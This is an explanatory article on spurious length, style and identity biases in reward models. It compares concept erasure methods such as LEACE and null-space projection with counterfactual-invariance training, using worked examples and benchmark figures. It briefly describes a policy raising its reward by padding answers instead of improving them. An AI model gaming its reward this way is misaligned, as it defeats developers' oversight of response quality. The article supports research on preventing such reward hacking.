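# Removing length, style and identity signals from reward models: concept erasure compared with counterfactual training

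## How reward models pick up length, style and identity signals

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number scoring how good the response is. Developers of language models use it in place of a person to judge each response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a language model (the policy) to write responses that score highly. In best-of-N selection, they sample N responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. They also use scores to filter training data.

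Reward models often score long answers higher than short ones of equal quality, bulleted lists higher than the same points in prose, and confident answers higher than hedged ones. Signs of identity, such as a name, a dialect or a stated religion, can also affect the score. A spurious signal is a feature that predicts preference in the training data but should not itself change the score. If the score depends on length, for example, a policy can raise its reward by padding its answers instead of improving them.

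The two main remedies are concept erasure, which edits a trained reward model so that its internal state no longer carries the unwanted concept, and counterfactual training, which trains the model to give the same score when only that concept changes.

### From preference pairs to a score

The training data consist of prompts with two responses each, one of which an annotator (a person or another model) preferred. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that ties the probability of a choice to the difference between two scores:

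P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the network to minimise the loss that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues set out in *RewardBench 2* (2025), which amounts to

L = −mean of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

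with y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one.

This loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 points to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change the loss, so training doesn't determine that offset. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) develops this point. If a user's name in the prompt shifts the scores of all answers equally, their ranking stays the same. The name does harm when it changes which answer scores highest, or when someone compares scores across prompts.

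Developers usually build the network from a language model that they have already fine-tuned to answer prompts. They replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues describe in *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025). This new layer is the reward head. Its input is the final activation, the vector of numbers that the network has computed by the end of the response. In the common linear case, which Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, also assume, the score is

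r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

where h is the activation, w a vector of weights and b a constant. The gap between two responses is then w · (h₁ − h₂). Anything that moves the activation along w moves the score, and nothing in the loss singles out quality. Length and layout leave traces in h, and training will use any trace that helps to predict the annotators' choices.

### How a leaning in the data becomes a leaning in the score

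Suppose a data set has 100 pairs of answers, and one answer in each pair is 100 words longer than the other. Annotators chose the longer answer 70 times, because it more often contained a step that the shorter one skipped. A simple reward model whose only input is length gives c points per extra 100 words. Its loss is −0.7 log σ(c) − 0.3 log σ(−c), which is lowest where σ(c) = 0.7, at c = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Every extra 100 words therefore adds 0.85 points, even though nobody asked the annotators to judge length. Padding an answer with 300 words of repetition adds 2.5 points, and the model then predicts a 93 percent chance that a person would prefer the padded version to the original.

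A real reward model can use much more than length. If its activation perfectly encoded whether the missing step was present, and annotators cared about nothing else, the best fit would put no weight on length. Length gets weight to the extent that the network encodes the real reason poorly or that annotators did like long answers for their own sake. Adding more pairs of the same kind only makes the estimate of that weight more precise, and Wang and colleagues accordingly argue that larger data sets do not solve the problem.

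In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) counted such leanings in 2,500 examples from the Skywork preference data, which developers have used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time, which corresponds to a bonus of about 0.64 points by the arithmetic above. Even a small fixed bonus decides every comparison in which the answers are otherwise equal, so a two-in-three tendency among annotators can become a nearly consistent preference in the model's scores. On pairs rewritten to differ mainly in structure, the models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured the structured version 89.5 percent of the time.

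People mostly liked those lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 percent of the structure pairs. Disagreement exceeded 50 percent for both jargon and vagueness. Yet annotators had picked the jargon-laden answer only 54.4 percent of the time in the training data. At least in this case, the strength of the preference in the data was a poor predictor of the size of the bias in the score.

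### When a signal is spurious

Some features should never affect a reward model's score, such as the position of the correct option in a list or the asker's surname in an arithmetic problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that the position of the correct answer affected the accuracy of all five reward models they examined. Removing a signal like this should not make a reward model worse, provided the correction removes nothing else.

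Length and identity are harder to handle because they matter for some prompts. A one-line definition and a worked proof need different lengths. A patient's age or pregnancy changes the right answer to a question about a drug but is irrelevant to feedback on a cover letter. A reward model that ignored identity everywhere would score the cover letter feedback more fairly, but it would score answers about the drug worse, perhaps dangerously so.

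A feature can also correlate with quality without causing it. In the example of the 100 pairs, longer answers were better because they contained the missing step, which padding would not have supplied. Length was still useful evidence for a model that could not detect the step. Removing that evidence may lower accuracy until the model learns to use better evidence. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a retraining run that reweighted the training pairs by length alone raised accuracy on pairs where style favours the wrong answer, but lowered the score on the general benchmark RewardBench 2 by 9.4 points. The length-only run was an untuned baseline, so a gentler length correction might have caused a smaller drop.

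*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the distinction between spurious and structurally relevant features. A feature is spurious if the expected true quality of a response does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other listed features are fixed, and structurally relevant otherwise. Whether a feature counts as spurious therefore depends on which other features are listed and which responses are considered, and preference data alone cannot fully settle it. Length is often structurally relevant because it is partly informative. Calling it spurious is partly the developer's decision about what the score is for.

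### Two remedies and what they need

Concept erasure is applied to a trained reward model. A researcher collects examples with and without the concept, finds a direction in activation space that separates them, and removes each activation's component along that direction before the reward head computes the score. Fein and colleagues obtained a length direction from verbose and concise correct answers to the same mathematics questions. If the head is linear, a researcher can instead edit its weight vector w, as Liu and colleagues do. Both versions require access to the model's weights and labels for the concept, but no retraining of the network. A researcher must also identify the concept beforehand, and erasing it removes any other information that lies along the same direction.

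Training for counterfactual invariance aims at a stronger property, which is that a response would get the same score if only the spurious signal were different. The direct method uses paired rewrites, two versions of a response that ideally differ only in that signal, but these are hard to make. Wang and colleagues note that it is difficult to say what a response of length 100 would have been at length 50, since cutting words tends to cut content. Their method instead adds an independence penalty to the loss, which pushes the model's outputs towards the same distribution at every length. It requires only a measured value of the signal for each training response, not rewrites. Both methods need preference data and the computing power to train or fine-tune the model.

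### How researchers measure the bias

A correction has to reduce the bias without damaging the reward model's general accuracy, and researchers use different tests for the two. For general accuracy, many use RewardBench 2, which has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus and ties. In the first five, the reward model scores four responses, one of them correct, so guessing yields 25 percent. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Its score accounts for whether every right answer outscores every wrong one, and whether the margin between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domains. The best model in Malik and colleagues' published ranking scored 84.1.

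*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) isolates the effect of style. For each prompt, it includes a correct and an incorrect response, each in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

- Easy accuracy covers the three comparisons in which the correct response has the richer style.
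- Normal accuracy covers the three in which both have the same style.
- Hard accuracy covers the three in which the incorrect response has the richer style.

In one of their examples, a correct sentence explaining Schrödinger's cat by quantum superposition scored 4.48. Wrongly replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" lowered the score only to 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66.

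The leading model of 2024 on this benchmark scored 89.0 percent on Easy and 46.6 percent on Hard, which is below chance (50 percent). *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 91.9 and 70.1 percent for its 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, narrowing the gap from 42 points to 22. The gap is a better measure of bias than Hard accuracy alone. For example, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, also in the 2024 results, scored 69.4 percent on Hard but only 57.5 percent on Easy, which suggests a bias towards plain, short answers.

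A measure that takes less work is the correlation between reward and a count taken from the text. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for instance, measures length in characters. The correlation can be pooled across responses to all prompts or computed separately for each prompt, and the two can have opposite signs. Suppose two answers to a trivia question have 50 and 100 words and score 2 and 1, while two answers to an essay question have 400 and 450 words and score 5 and 4. The pooled correlation is 0.89, even though the shorter answer to each question scores higher. Subtracting 3 from both essay scores lowers the pooled correlation to −0.14 without changing the ranking within either question.

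Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores changes neither which response best-of-N selection picks nor the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning. For both uses, the within-prompt correlation therefore matters more than the pooled one. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published length correction that cut the average pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, and found that the within-prompt correlation had grown stronger in three of four state-of-the-art reward models. Pooled comparisons still matter for filtering data across prompts. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's average score, estimated from separate responses, from its responses' scores, the data selected by all six of their main reward models became less helpful, so the differences between prompts' averages were not just noise.

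### Biases in current reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and several have curated their training data to reduce it. Fein and colleagues tested the resulting reward models on grade-school mathematics. For each question, they took an incorrect answer, a correct one of similar length (171 words on average) and a verbose rewrite of the correct one (477 words). They measured how often the correct answer outscored the incorrect one.

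| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins (%) | Verbose correct answer wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |

The old DeBERTa model has the well-known bias toward long answers. It could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones at normal length, but it scored long correct answers above short wrong ones. The four newer models are biased against long answers. They score a correct answer below a wrong one more often when the correct answer is wordy, by 25 percentage points in the AllenAI model.

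These newer models may not penalize length in general. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B loses 14 points on verbose answers here, but richer style still helps an answer on RM-Bench, where the model scores 22 points higher on the Easy split than on the Hard one. This is probably because the two tests lengthen answers differently. The long versions in RM-Bench are full answers, often with formatting, and the short ones are summaries of them, whereas the verbose mathematics answers are padded copies of solutions that were already complete. A fixed deduction per word could reduce one of these errors and increase the other.

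Other signals also persist. Across the five models, correct answers beat wrong ones 22.6 percentage points less often on average when they began with an admission of uncertainty. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question the model could otherwise get right, the models favored the user's answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases. Liu and colleagues assembled a set of human votes in which style conflicts with the answer people chose. Before any correction, their five reward models matched the human choice in 32.8 percent of these pairs on average, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, from the same recent series, matched it in 22.9 percent.

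## Theory: what linear erasure guarantees

Linear concept erasure guarantees that responses with and without a concept receive the same average reward, provided the reward head is linear and the edit acts on the head's input. The guarantee covers only averages, and only for the kind of responses used to fit the edit. Erasure removes the whole difference in average reward between the two groups, including any part that reflects real differences in quality.

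The mathematics of linear erasure comes from work on text classifiers and language models, where researchers wanted to hide gender from a classifier or find out whether a model uses part-of-speech information. It also applies to reward models because a linear reward head is a linear predictor.

### Linear guardedness

Let h be the activation that a response produces, and let z be the response's concept label, such as 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one. A linear predictor estimates z as b + v·h, where b is a constant and v is a vector of weights. A constant predictor gives the same estimate for every response.

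Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, called a concept linearly guarded when no linear classifier predicts it more accurately than always guessing the most common label. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, used expected loss instead of accuracy. They called a concept linearly guarded when, for every non-negative convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. These losses include squared error and the logarithmic loss used to train classifiers.

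They proved that this property is equivalent to each of the following:

- The mean activation is the same in every group.
- Every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the label.
- Every linear function of the activation has the same average in every group.

The last condition, which fairness researchers call statistical parity, is the useful one for reward models because the reward is a linear function of the final activation.

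The proof that equal means are enough rests on Jensen's inequality. Take any linear predictor and replace each of its outputs with the average output for that response's group. With a convex loss, this replacement cannot raise the expected loss. For example, if the predictor outputs 0.2 and 0.8 for two long responses, whose correct label is 1, the squared errors are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. Replacing both outputs with 0.5 lowers the average to 0.25. Because the predictor is linear, its average output for a group equals its output at the group's mean activation. If the groups share one mean, the averaged outputs are all the same number, and so they amount to a constant guess. In symbols, for any convex loss L,

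E[L(b + v·h, z)] ≥ E[L(b + v·E[h | z], z)] = E[L(b + v·E[h], z)]

The right-hand side is the loss of a constant predictor, so no linear predictor can beat the best constant.

The converse also holds. If the covariance between h and z is not zero, some linear predictor has a lower logarithmic loss than the best constant guess. At that constant guess, where all weights are zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is minus the covariance, so moving the weights slightly in the direction of the covariance lowers the loss.

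For a yes-or-no concept, the covariance is p(1 − p)δ, where p is the share of responses with the concept and δ is the difference between the two mean activations. An edit that multiplies activations by a matrix P and adds a constant therefore guards the concept exactly when Pδ = 0. The matrix only has to send the direction of δ to zero, so a researcher can choose what it does to every other direction.

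### Difference-of-means projection and LEACE

Suppose a reward model's activation has only two coordinates, and its head has weights (1, 0.25) and no constant. The first coordinate represents quality, and the second reflects length but not quality. Long and short responses are equally common. Long ones have mean activation (1, 2) and short ones (0, 0), so the difference in means is δ = (1, 2). Within each group, the first coordinate has variance 1, the second has variance 4, and the two are uncorrelated. Long responses score 1 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 points higher on average, and their higher quality justifies 1.0 of those points.

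The simplest edit is difference-of-means projection, the form of null-space projection that Fein and colleagues applied to reward models. They scale δ to length 1, call the result p, and compute

h′ = h − α(p·h)p

with the strength α set to 1 in nearly all their experiments. At α = 1 the difference in means disappears, and at α = 0.5 half of it would remain. To remove several biases at once, they first make the directions perpendicular to each other.

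A mean-centred version subtracts p(p·(h − μ)) instead, where μ is the overall mean activation, here (0.5, 1). For example, a response at (3, 1) scores 3.25. Its offset from the mean is (2.5, 0), so the projection shifts the response by −0.5 × (1, 2), which puts it at (2.5, 0) with a score of 2.5. Without centring, its score would be 1.75. Every other score would also be 0.75 lower, so the ranking would be the same.

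LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, removes the same direction but changes the activations as little as possible on average. Its formula is

h′ = h − Σ^(1/2) Π Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The formula has three steps:

1. Subtract the mean and whiten the result, which means rescaling it with Σ^(−1/2) so that all directions have variance 1 and none are correlated.
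2. Use Π to keep only the part that lies along the whitened concept direction, Σ^(−1/2)δ. A concept with more than two values has several such directions.
3. Undo the whitening and subtract this part from the original activation.

In the example, both methods subtract some multiple t of (1, 2) from the activation. They differ in how they compute t from the coordinates h₁ and h₂:

- The orthogonal projection uses t = (h₁ + 2h₂ − 2.5)/5.
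- LEACE uses t = (h₁ + 0.5h₂ − 1)/2.

Both formulas average 0.5 for long responses and −0.5 for short ones, so both close the gap. LEACE puts less weight on the second coordinate because that coordinate varies more within each group, which makes a unit increase in it weaker evidence that a response is long. For the response at (3, 1), LEACE gives t = 1.25, so the activation moves to (1.75, −1.5) and the score falls to 1.375.

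LEACE moves this response further than the orthogonal projection does, but over all responses its mean squared change to the activation is smaller, 3.75 against 4.65. Belrose and colleagues proved that no other edit of this type makes a smaller mean squared change, however one weights the directions when measuring it. One such weighting counts only movement along the reward head's weights, so LEACE also makes the smallest mean squared change to the reward, 1.69 here against 2.09 for the orthogonal projection.

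Orthogonal projection isn't always the optimal edit. It moves each point to the nearest point on a given line or plane, but moving the points to a different line or plane can change them less on average. Belrose and colleagues give an example in which the first coordinate is −1 or 1 at random and the second is the first plus a random label of −1 or 1. Only the second coordinate carries linear information about the label. Orthogonal projection sets that coordinate to zero, which gives a mean squared change of 2. Replacing it with a copy of the first coordinate also removes the information, because the first coordinate is independent of the label. The mean squared change is then only 1. LEACE makes replacements of this kind wherever the activations are correlated.

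LEACE and difference-of-means projection are identical when the activations are already centred and whitened, because there are no correlations for LEACE to exploit. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved this in *MidSteer* for the standard practice of subtracting a concept's direction from a model's activations. Real activations are rarely white, so difference-of-means projection usually gives the same guarantee as LEACE but changes the activations more. Its advantage is that it needs only two averages and no covariance matrix.

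### Iterative null-space projection

In iterative null-space projection, an older method, Ravfogel and colleagues train a linear classifier to predict the concept, remove the direction it uses, and train a new classifier on the edited activations. They repeat this until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common class. Each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so n rounds remove up to n dimensions for a yes-or-no concept.

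The method needs many rounds because the best direction for classifying is generally not the direction in which the means differ. If the activations in the two-coordinate example are normally distributed within each group, the best classifier uses h₁ + 0.5h₂ and is right 76 percent of the time. Removing its direction, (1, 0.5), leaves only the perpendicular direction (−1, 2), along which the means still differ, so a second classifier is right 64 percent of the time. Removing that direction too leaves no dimensions, and every response gets the same score. A single projection along δ would have guarded the concept and kept one of the two dimensions.

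*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) measured how much erasing grammatical properties from the activations of the language model BERT reduced its accuracy at predicting words. Erasing syntactic dependencies, which have 41 labels, took 779 projections with iterative null-space projection and 41 with either difference-of-means projection or LEACE. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1 percent to 8.7 percent after the iterative method, 79.5 percent after difference-of-means projection and 86.8 percent after LEACE.

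They also removed equal numbers of random directions as a control. Removing 779, to match the iterative method's projections, lowered accuracy to 4.7 percent. This was a larger drop than removing syntax had caused, so the damage could not be attributed to the loss of syntax. Removing 41 random directions left accuracy at about 94 percent. The same control is worth running on a reward model, where a drop in benchmark accuracy after erasure might come from losing the concept or merely from disturbing the activations.

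### What a linear reward head does with equal means

After any of these edits, long and short responses have the same mean activation at the reward head's input, so a linear head gives them the same mean reward. In the example, the gap falls from 1.5 to 0, which removes the 1.0 points that came from quality as well as the 0.5 points that came from the length trace.

Since the edit and the head are both linear, a developer can merge them into a new head and leave the activations unchanged. The orthogonal projection is equivalent to changing the head's weights from (1, 0.25) to (0.7, −0.35) and adding a constant of 0.75. LEACE is equivalent to changing them to (0.25, −0.125) and adding the same constant. Both edits reduce the weight on quality and make the weight on the length trace negative, so on average the penalty for length cancels the credit for quality.

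These weights show how the corrected model would score changes to a single response. Padding that raises the length trace by 2 and leaves quality unchanged used to add 0.5 points to the reward. After LEACE, it subtracts 0.25. Adding a missing step that raises quality by 1 and the length trace by 2 used to add 1.5 points, but after either edit it adds nothing. This is because the change is exactly δ, and every edit that guards the concept must make the reward insensitive to a shift of δ.

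LEACE reduces the weight on quality more than the orthogonal projection does, even though it changes the activations less overall. The two coordinates indicate length equally well, but quality varies over a narrower range, so each extra point of quality is stronger evidence of length than a point on the length trace. LEACE therefore counts each point of quality more heavily and treats the high quality of the response at (3, 1) as evidence of length.

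### Erasure when the label is known

LEACE needs labelled examples for fitting but no label for a new response. If the label is available for every response, as it is for a word count, a smaller edit is possible. Belrose and colleagues call it Oracle LEACE. It fits a linear regression that predicts the activation from the label and keeps the residual, the part of the activation that the label does not predict. It then restores the overall mean. For a yes-or-no concept, EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* reduces the formula to

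h′ = h − (z − p)δ

With equally common groups, this subtracts δ/2 from each long response and adds δ/2 to each short one.

If the reward head is linear with weight vector w, the erasure changes the reward by −(z − p)(w·δ). Regressing the reward on the label, keeping the residual and adding back the mean reward gives the same result without access to the activations. In the example, each long response loses 0.75 points and each short one gains 0.75, so the response at (3, 1) ends at 2.5 if it is long and 4.0 if it is short.

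Oracle LEACE leaves differences between two long responses, or between two short ones, unchanged, with the full weight of 1 on quality. This is an advantage over LEACE and difference-of-means projection, which also change comparisons within a group. However, Oracle LEACE still removes the average quality advantage of long responses, and it needs a reliable label for every response the reward model scores. Such labels are easy to get for length but harder for hedging, flattery or dialect.

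Because the edit depends on the label, it can add information about the label to the activations in a nonlinear form. In preliminary experiments by EleutherAI, deep networks trained from scratch on activations edited this way often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original activations. Ordinary LEACE cannot add information about the label, because it applies the same function to every activation. A fixed linear head cannot use the nonlinear information to give the groups different mean rewards, so this risk matters mainly to developers who plan to train further layers on the edited activations.

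### Erasure at earlier layers

The guarantee about mean reward holds only if nothing but a linear head follows the edit. After an edit to an earlier layer, the remaining nonlinear layers can turn other differences between the groups into a difference in means. Suppose that after an edit, one coordinate is 2 or −2 with equal probability for long responses and 1 or −1 with equal probability for short ones. Both groups have mean 0, so length is linearly erased from this coordinate. If the next layer computes its absolute value, long responses now average 2 and short ones average 1. A linear head that puts weight on this value will again give the two groups different mean rewards.

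Belrose and colleagues responded with concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. They fit the edits one layer at a time rather than all on the unedited model, because an edit at one layer changes the activations that reach the next. They fit LEACE to the activations entering the first layer, edit those activations, run them through the layer, fit LEACE to the output, and continue to the end of the model. After scrubbing, no linear function can recover the concept from the activations at any edited point, though nonlinear traces may survive between those points.

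"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" tests the method by removing part-of-speech information from the Pythia and LLaMA language models and measuring their error in predicting text, in bits per byte. Erasure raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's error from 0.69 to 1.73. Erasing random directions instead left it at 0.69, so the model relied on the part-of-speech information itself. An orthogonal method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised the error to 3.24, nearly twice the LEACE figure, which suggests that it destroyed a good deal of unrelated information.

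During scrubbing, LEACE's projection can make activations longer, and at certain layers of some models they grew until the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues solved this by blending the LEACE matrix with an orthogonal projection whenever the edit would have increased the total variance. The blend keeps the guarantee because both matrices send δ to zero, so their weighted average does too.

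The scrubbing experiments edited the input of each transformer block. To equalise mean rewards, a developer scrubbing a reward model would also have to edit the input of the reward head, and that edit alone is enough to guarantee equal means. Scrubbing the earlier layers is meant to stop the network from using the concept in intermediate computations whose results would reach the head in another form.

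### Keeping the information that the task needs

LEACE minimises the total change to the activations, regardless of which information is useful. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) add a second requirement. Their method, SPLINCE (first circulated as SPLICE), makes the covariance between the activations and the unwanted concept zero and leaves the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label unchanged. If c is the covariance of the activations with the task label, the projection P must satisfy both Pδ = 0 and Pc = c. This is impossible if c points in the same direction as δ, because the activations then contain no linear signal about the task that is separate from the concept.

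For a reward model, the task label might record whether a response is correct. The mathematics also allows annotators' preferences as the label, but these may be biased towards length, and SPLINCE preserves covariance with whatever label is used.

If the task label in the two-coordinate example is quality, its covariance with the activation is (1.25, 0.5). The second number is nonzero because long responses are both better and higher on the length trace. SPLINCE then gives the last row of this table.

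| Edit | Weight on quality | Weight on length trace | Covariance of reward with quality | Score at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.25 | 1.375 | 3.25 |
| Orthogonal projection | 0.7 | −0.35 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| LEACE | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.25 | 1.375 |
| SPLINCE | 1.375 | −0.6875 | 1.375 | 4.1875 |

SPLINCE restores the covariance with quality to its original value, but only by stretching what remains after erasure. All three edited heads are multiples of (2, −1), the only direction in two dimensions perpendicular to (1, 2). They rank any set of responses identically, so best-of-N selection would pick the same response with each. With more than two coordinates, edits that remove the same direction can produce different rankings, and SPLINCE can then preserve a useful signal that LEACE would weaken.

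This difference disappears if the developer retrains a linear head on the edited activations without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Holstege and colleagues prove that projections which remove the same directions then lead to identical predictions. Let P and Q be two such projections. The difference between h and Qh lies entirely in the removed directions, so P sends it to zero and Ph = PQh. A linear head can therefore compute any score from Qh that it can compute from Ph, using different weights, and the reverse is true for the same reason. Since the same scoring functions are available with either projection, training arrives at the same one.

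The choice of projection matters again when the head stays fixed, as in Fein and colleagues' method, or when the training penalises large weights. If a projection shrinks a useful signal, the head needs larger weights to recover it, which increases the penalty. A developer who plans to retrain the head without a penalty can use whichever projection takes the least compute, provided it removes the right direction.

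### Limits of the guarantee

Long and short responses can have the same average reward after erasure and still be treated differently. Suppose three in four long responses score 1, the fourth scores −3, and every short response scores 0. Both groups average 0, but a long response outscores a short one 75 percent of the time. If a policy produces long and short responses equally often, best-of-4 selection returns a long one about 85 percent of the time, because it keeps only the highest-scoring response, however low the others score. On the same mix, a classifier that labels responses scoring above 0.5 as long would be right 87.5 percent of the time. This is consistent with Belrose and colleagues' definition of linear guardedness, which covers only convex losses and therefore not accuracy, but it violates Ravfogel and colleagues' definition, which is based on accuracy.

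Groups with equal means can also differ in spread, and selection then favours the group with more extreme scores. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) partly addresses this. After LEACE equalises the means, one version of the method removes the two directions in which the groups' covariances differ most, and a further stage then targets nonlinear information. Even when means and covariances match, a nonlinear probe may recover the concept from other features of the distribution.

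For a continuous signal such as word count, Belrose and colleagues extend the guarantee only to squared error. After erasure, a linear head's reward has no linear correlation with length, but it could still peak at medium length and fall off equally on both sides.

The guarantee also covers only the distribution used to fit the edit. In the example, the researcher fitted the edit to data in which longer responses were also better. On new prompts where long responses are only padded, the groups would differ by (0, 2) instead of (1, 2), and the LEACE-edited model would score long responses 0.25 points lower on average than short ones. If long responses differed only in quality, by (1, 0), it would score them 0.25 points higher.

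The same problem arises within a single data set. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender can be guarded across a collection of biographies and still be predictable among the nurses alone. For reward models, the most important subsets are the responses to individual prompts. The length correction that Lamparth and colleagues re-tested subtracts a smooth curve of reward against length, a nonlinear relative of the regression behind Oracle LEACE. It nearly removed the pooled correlation between reward and length, but not the correlation within prompts. On grade-school mathematics questions, the within-prompt correlation was stronger after the correction than before in all four state-of-the-art reward models, with longer answers scoring higher.

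A researcher can make the guarantee apply to within-prompt comparisons by subtracting each prompt's average activation and average length before fitting. After the edit, the within-prompt covariance between reward and length averages zero over the prompts, though it can still be positive or negative for individual prompts. Ravfogel and colleagues use a similar refinement, training each round's classifier on examples from a single profession.

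The hardest limit is that linear erasure cannot separate deserved differences from undeserved ones. The fitting procedure receives only activations and concept labels, which do not indicate how much of δ reflects quality. Some loss is unavoidable when the concept and quality are correlated. In the example, 20 percent of the variance in quality lies between the long and short groups. A linear readout of guarded activations has the same average in both groups, so it can explain at most the other 80 percent. Oracle LEACE preserves all of that 80 percent, while the three projections in the table leave only 40 percent because they also remove variation in quality within each group.

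Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure this kind of loss as interference, the relative drop in how well a linear probe predicts one concept after LEACE erases another. In the example, quality was perfectly readable before erasure and 40 percent readable after it, so the interference is 0.6. Interference is probably much lower for most pairs of concepts in a real model, whose activations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates to spread information over. It is easy to compute before deploying a correction if labels for quality exist. Pont and Garth also train a transformation that separates the unwanted concept from the task before erasure. Across their data sets and erasure methods, this raised accuracy on the worst-served subgroup by an average of 21.89 points and left about as much of the unwanted concept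 readable as erasure without the transformation.

Without such labels, the main safeguard is the choice of fitting data. Fein and colleagues, for example, compare verbose and concise answers that are all correct, so correctness does not differ between the groups. If the researcher in the example had used pairs of equal quality, the difference in means would have been (0, 2). Both LEACE and the orthogonal projection would then have removed only the length trace, leaving a head with weights (1, 0), and long responses would have kept the 1.0 points they deserved. Length would have remained partly predictable from the edited activations in the ordinary mix of responses, because better responses there tend to be longer. A correction that preserves deserved differences therefore cannot satisfy linear guardedness on that mix, so a probe that still detects length afterward does not by itself show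 that the correction failed.

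## Theory: what counterfactual invariance requires

Counterfactual invariance constrains the score of each response, whereas linear erasure equalises the average reward across groups of responses. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) defined counterfactual invariance for text classifiers in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, to capture failures such as a sentiment score that changes with the gender of a sentence's subject. Wang and colleagues later applied it to reward models.

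Let T be a prompt with its response, and let Z be the signal, such as length. T(z) is the text as it would have been if the signal had taken the value z. A reward r is counterfactually invariant to Z if

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all values z and z′

except perhaps for texts that occur with probability zero.

A reward model can give long and short versions of responses the same average reward without being counterfactually invariant to length. If padding raised the scores of half of all responses by 1 point and lowered the rest by 1 point, the mean would stay the same, but every score would change.

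### The parts of a text that a signal affects

Under mild conditions, every text has a part that the signal does not causally affect, and a reward is invariant exactly when it depends on that part alone. Veitch and colleagues divide the rest of the text by whether it also bears on the label. Take a worked solution to a mathematics problem, and suppose that a shorter version would have had the same final answer but no filler and no explanation of the middle step. The solution then has three parts:

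- the final answer, which length does not affect
- the filler, which length affects and annotators ignore
- the explanation, which length affects and annotators value

The definition of counterfactual invariance leaves the developer to decide what counts as a shorter version of a response. If the shorter version can leave out the explanation, an invariant reward can use only the final answer, which would make it a poor judge of a tutor's work. But if the shorter version drops only filler, an invariant reward can also give credit for the explanation. Deciding what to change is easy for a name, which someone can replace without changing any other word, but hard for length or dialect.

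Fawkes and Evans (2023) proved in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant functions are those that use nothing the signal affects. If the signal affects every variable, only a constant function is invariant. Exceptions, such as a signal that adds exactly 2 to a number and so never changes whether it is odd or even, disappear if the model's probabilities change slightly. Deliberate edits to text are not typical of these models, since swapping a name leaves the other words unchanged. The result is more worrying for length, because cutting an essay in half may change nearly everything a reward model could use.

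### Paired rewrites and independence penalties

The direct route to invariance is to train on paired rewrites. A developer can add each pair to the training data as a tie, with the loss

−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

where d is the difference between the two scores. This loss is lowest at d = 0. Difference-of-means projection, fitted to the same pairs, would remove only the average difference between their activations, whereas the tie loss pushes the gap within each pair towards zero. The drawback is that the model learns to ignore whatever differs between the versions. If the long version of each answer is also more complete, training on ties teaches the model to ignore completeness.

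The other approach needs no rewritten responses. A length-invariant reward depends only on the part of the text that length does not affect. If that part has no other connection with length, the reward must have the same distribution among long responses as among short ones. Anyone can check this on ordinary data, and an independence penalty grows as the distributions diverge.

### The maximum mean discrepancy penalty

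Veitch and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both measure the departure with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, a distance between two distributions. It relies on a kernel k, a function that returns the similarity of two values. In the form that *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives, the squared distance between distributions P and Q is

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(a, a′)] − 2E[k(a, b)] + E[k(b, b′)]

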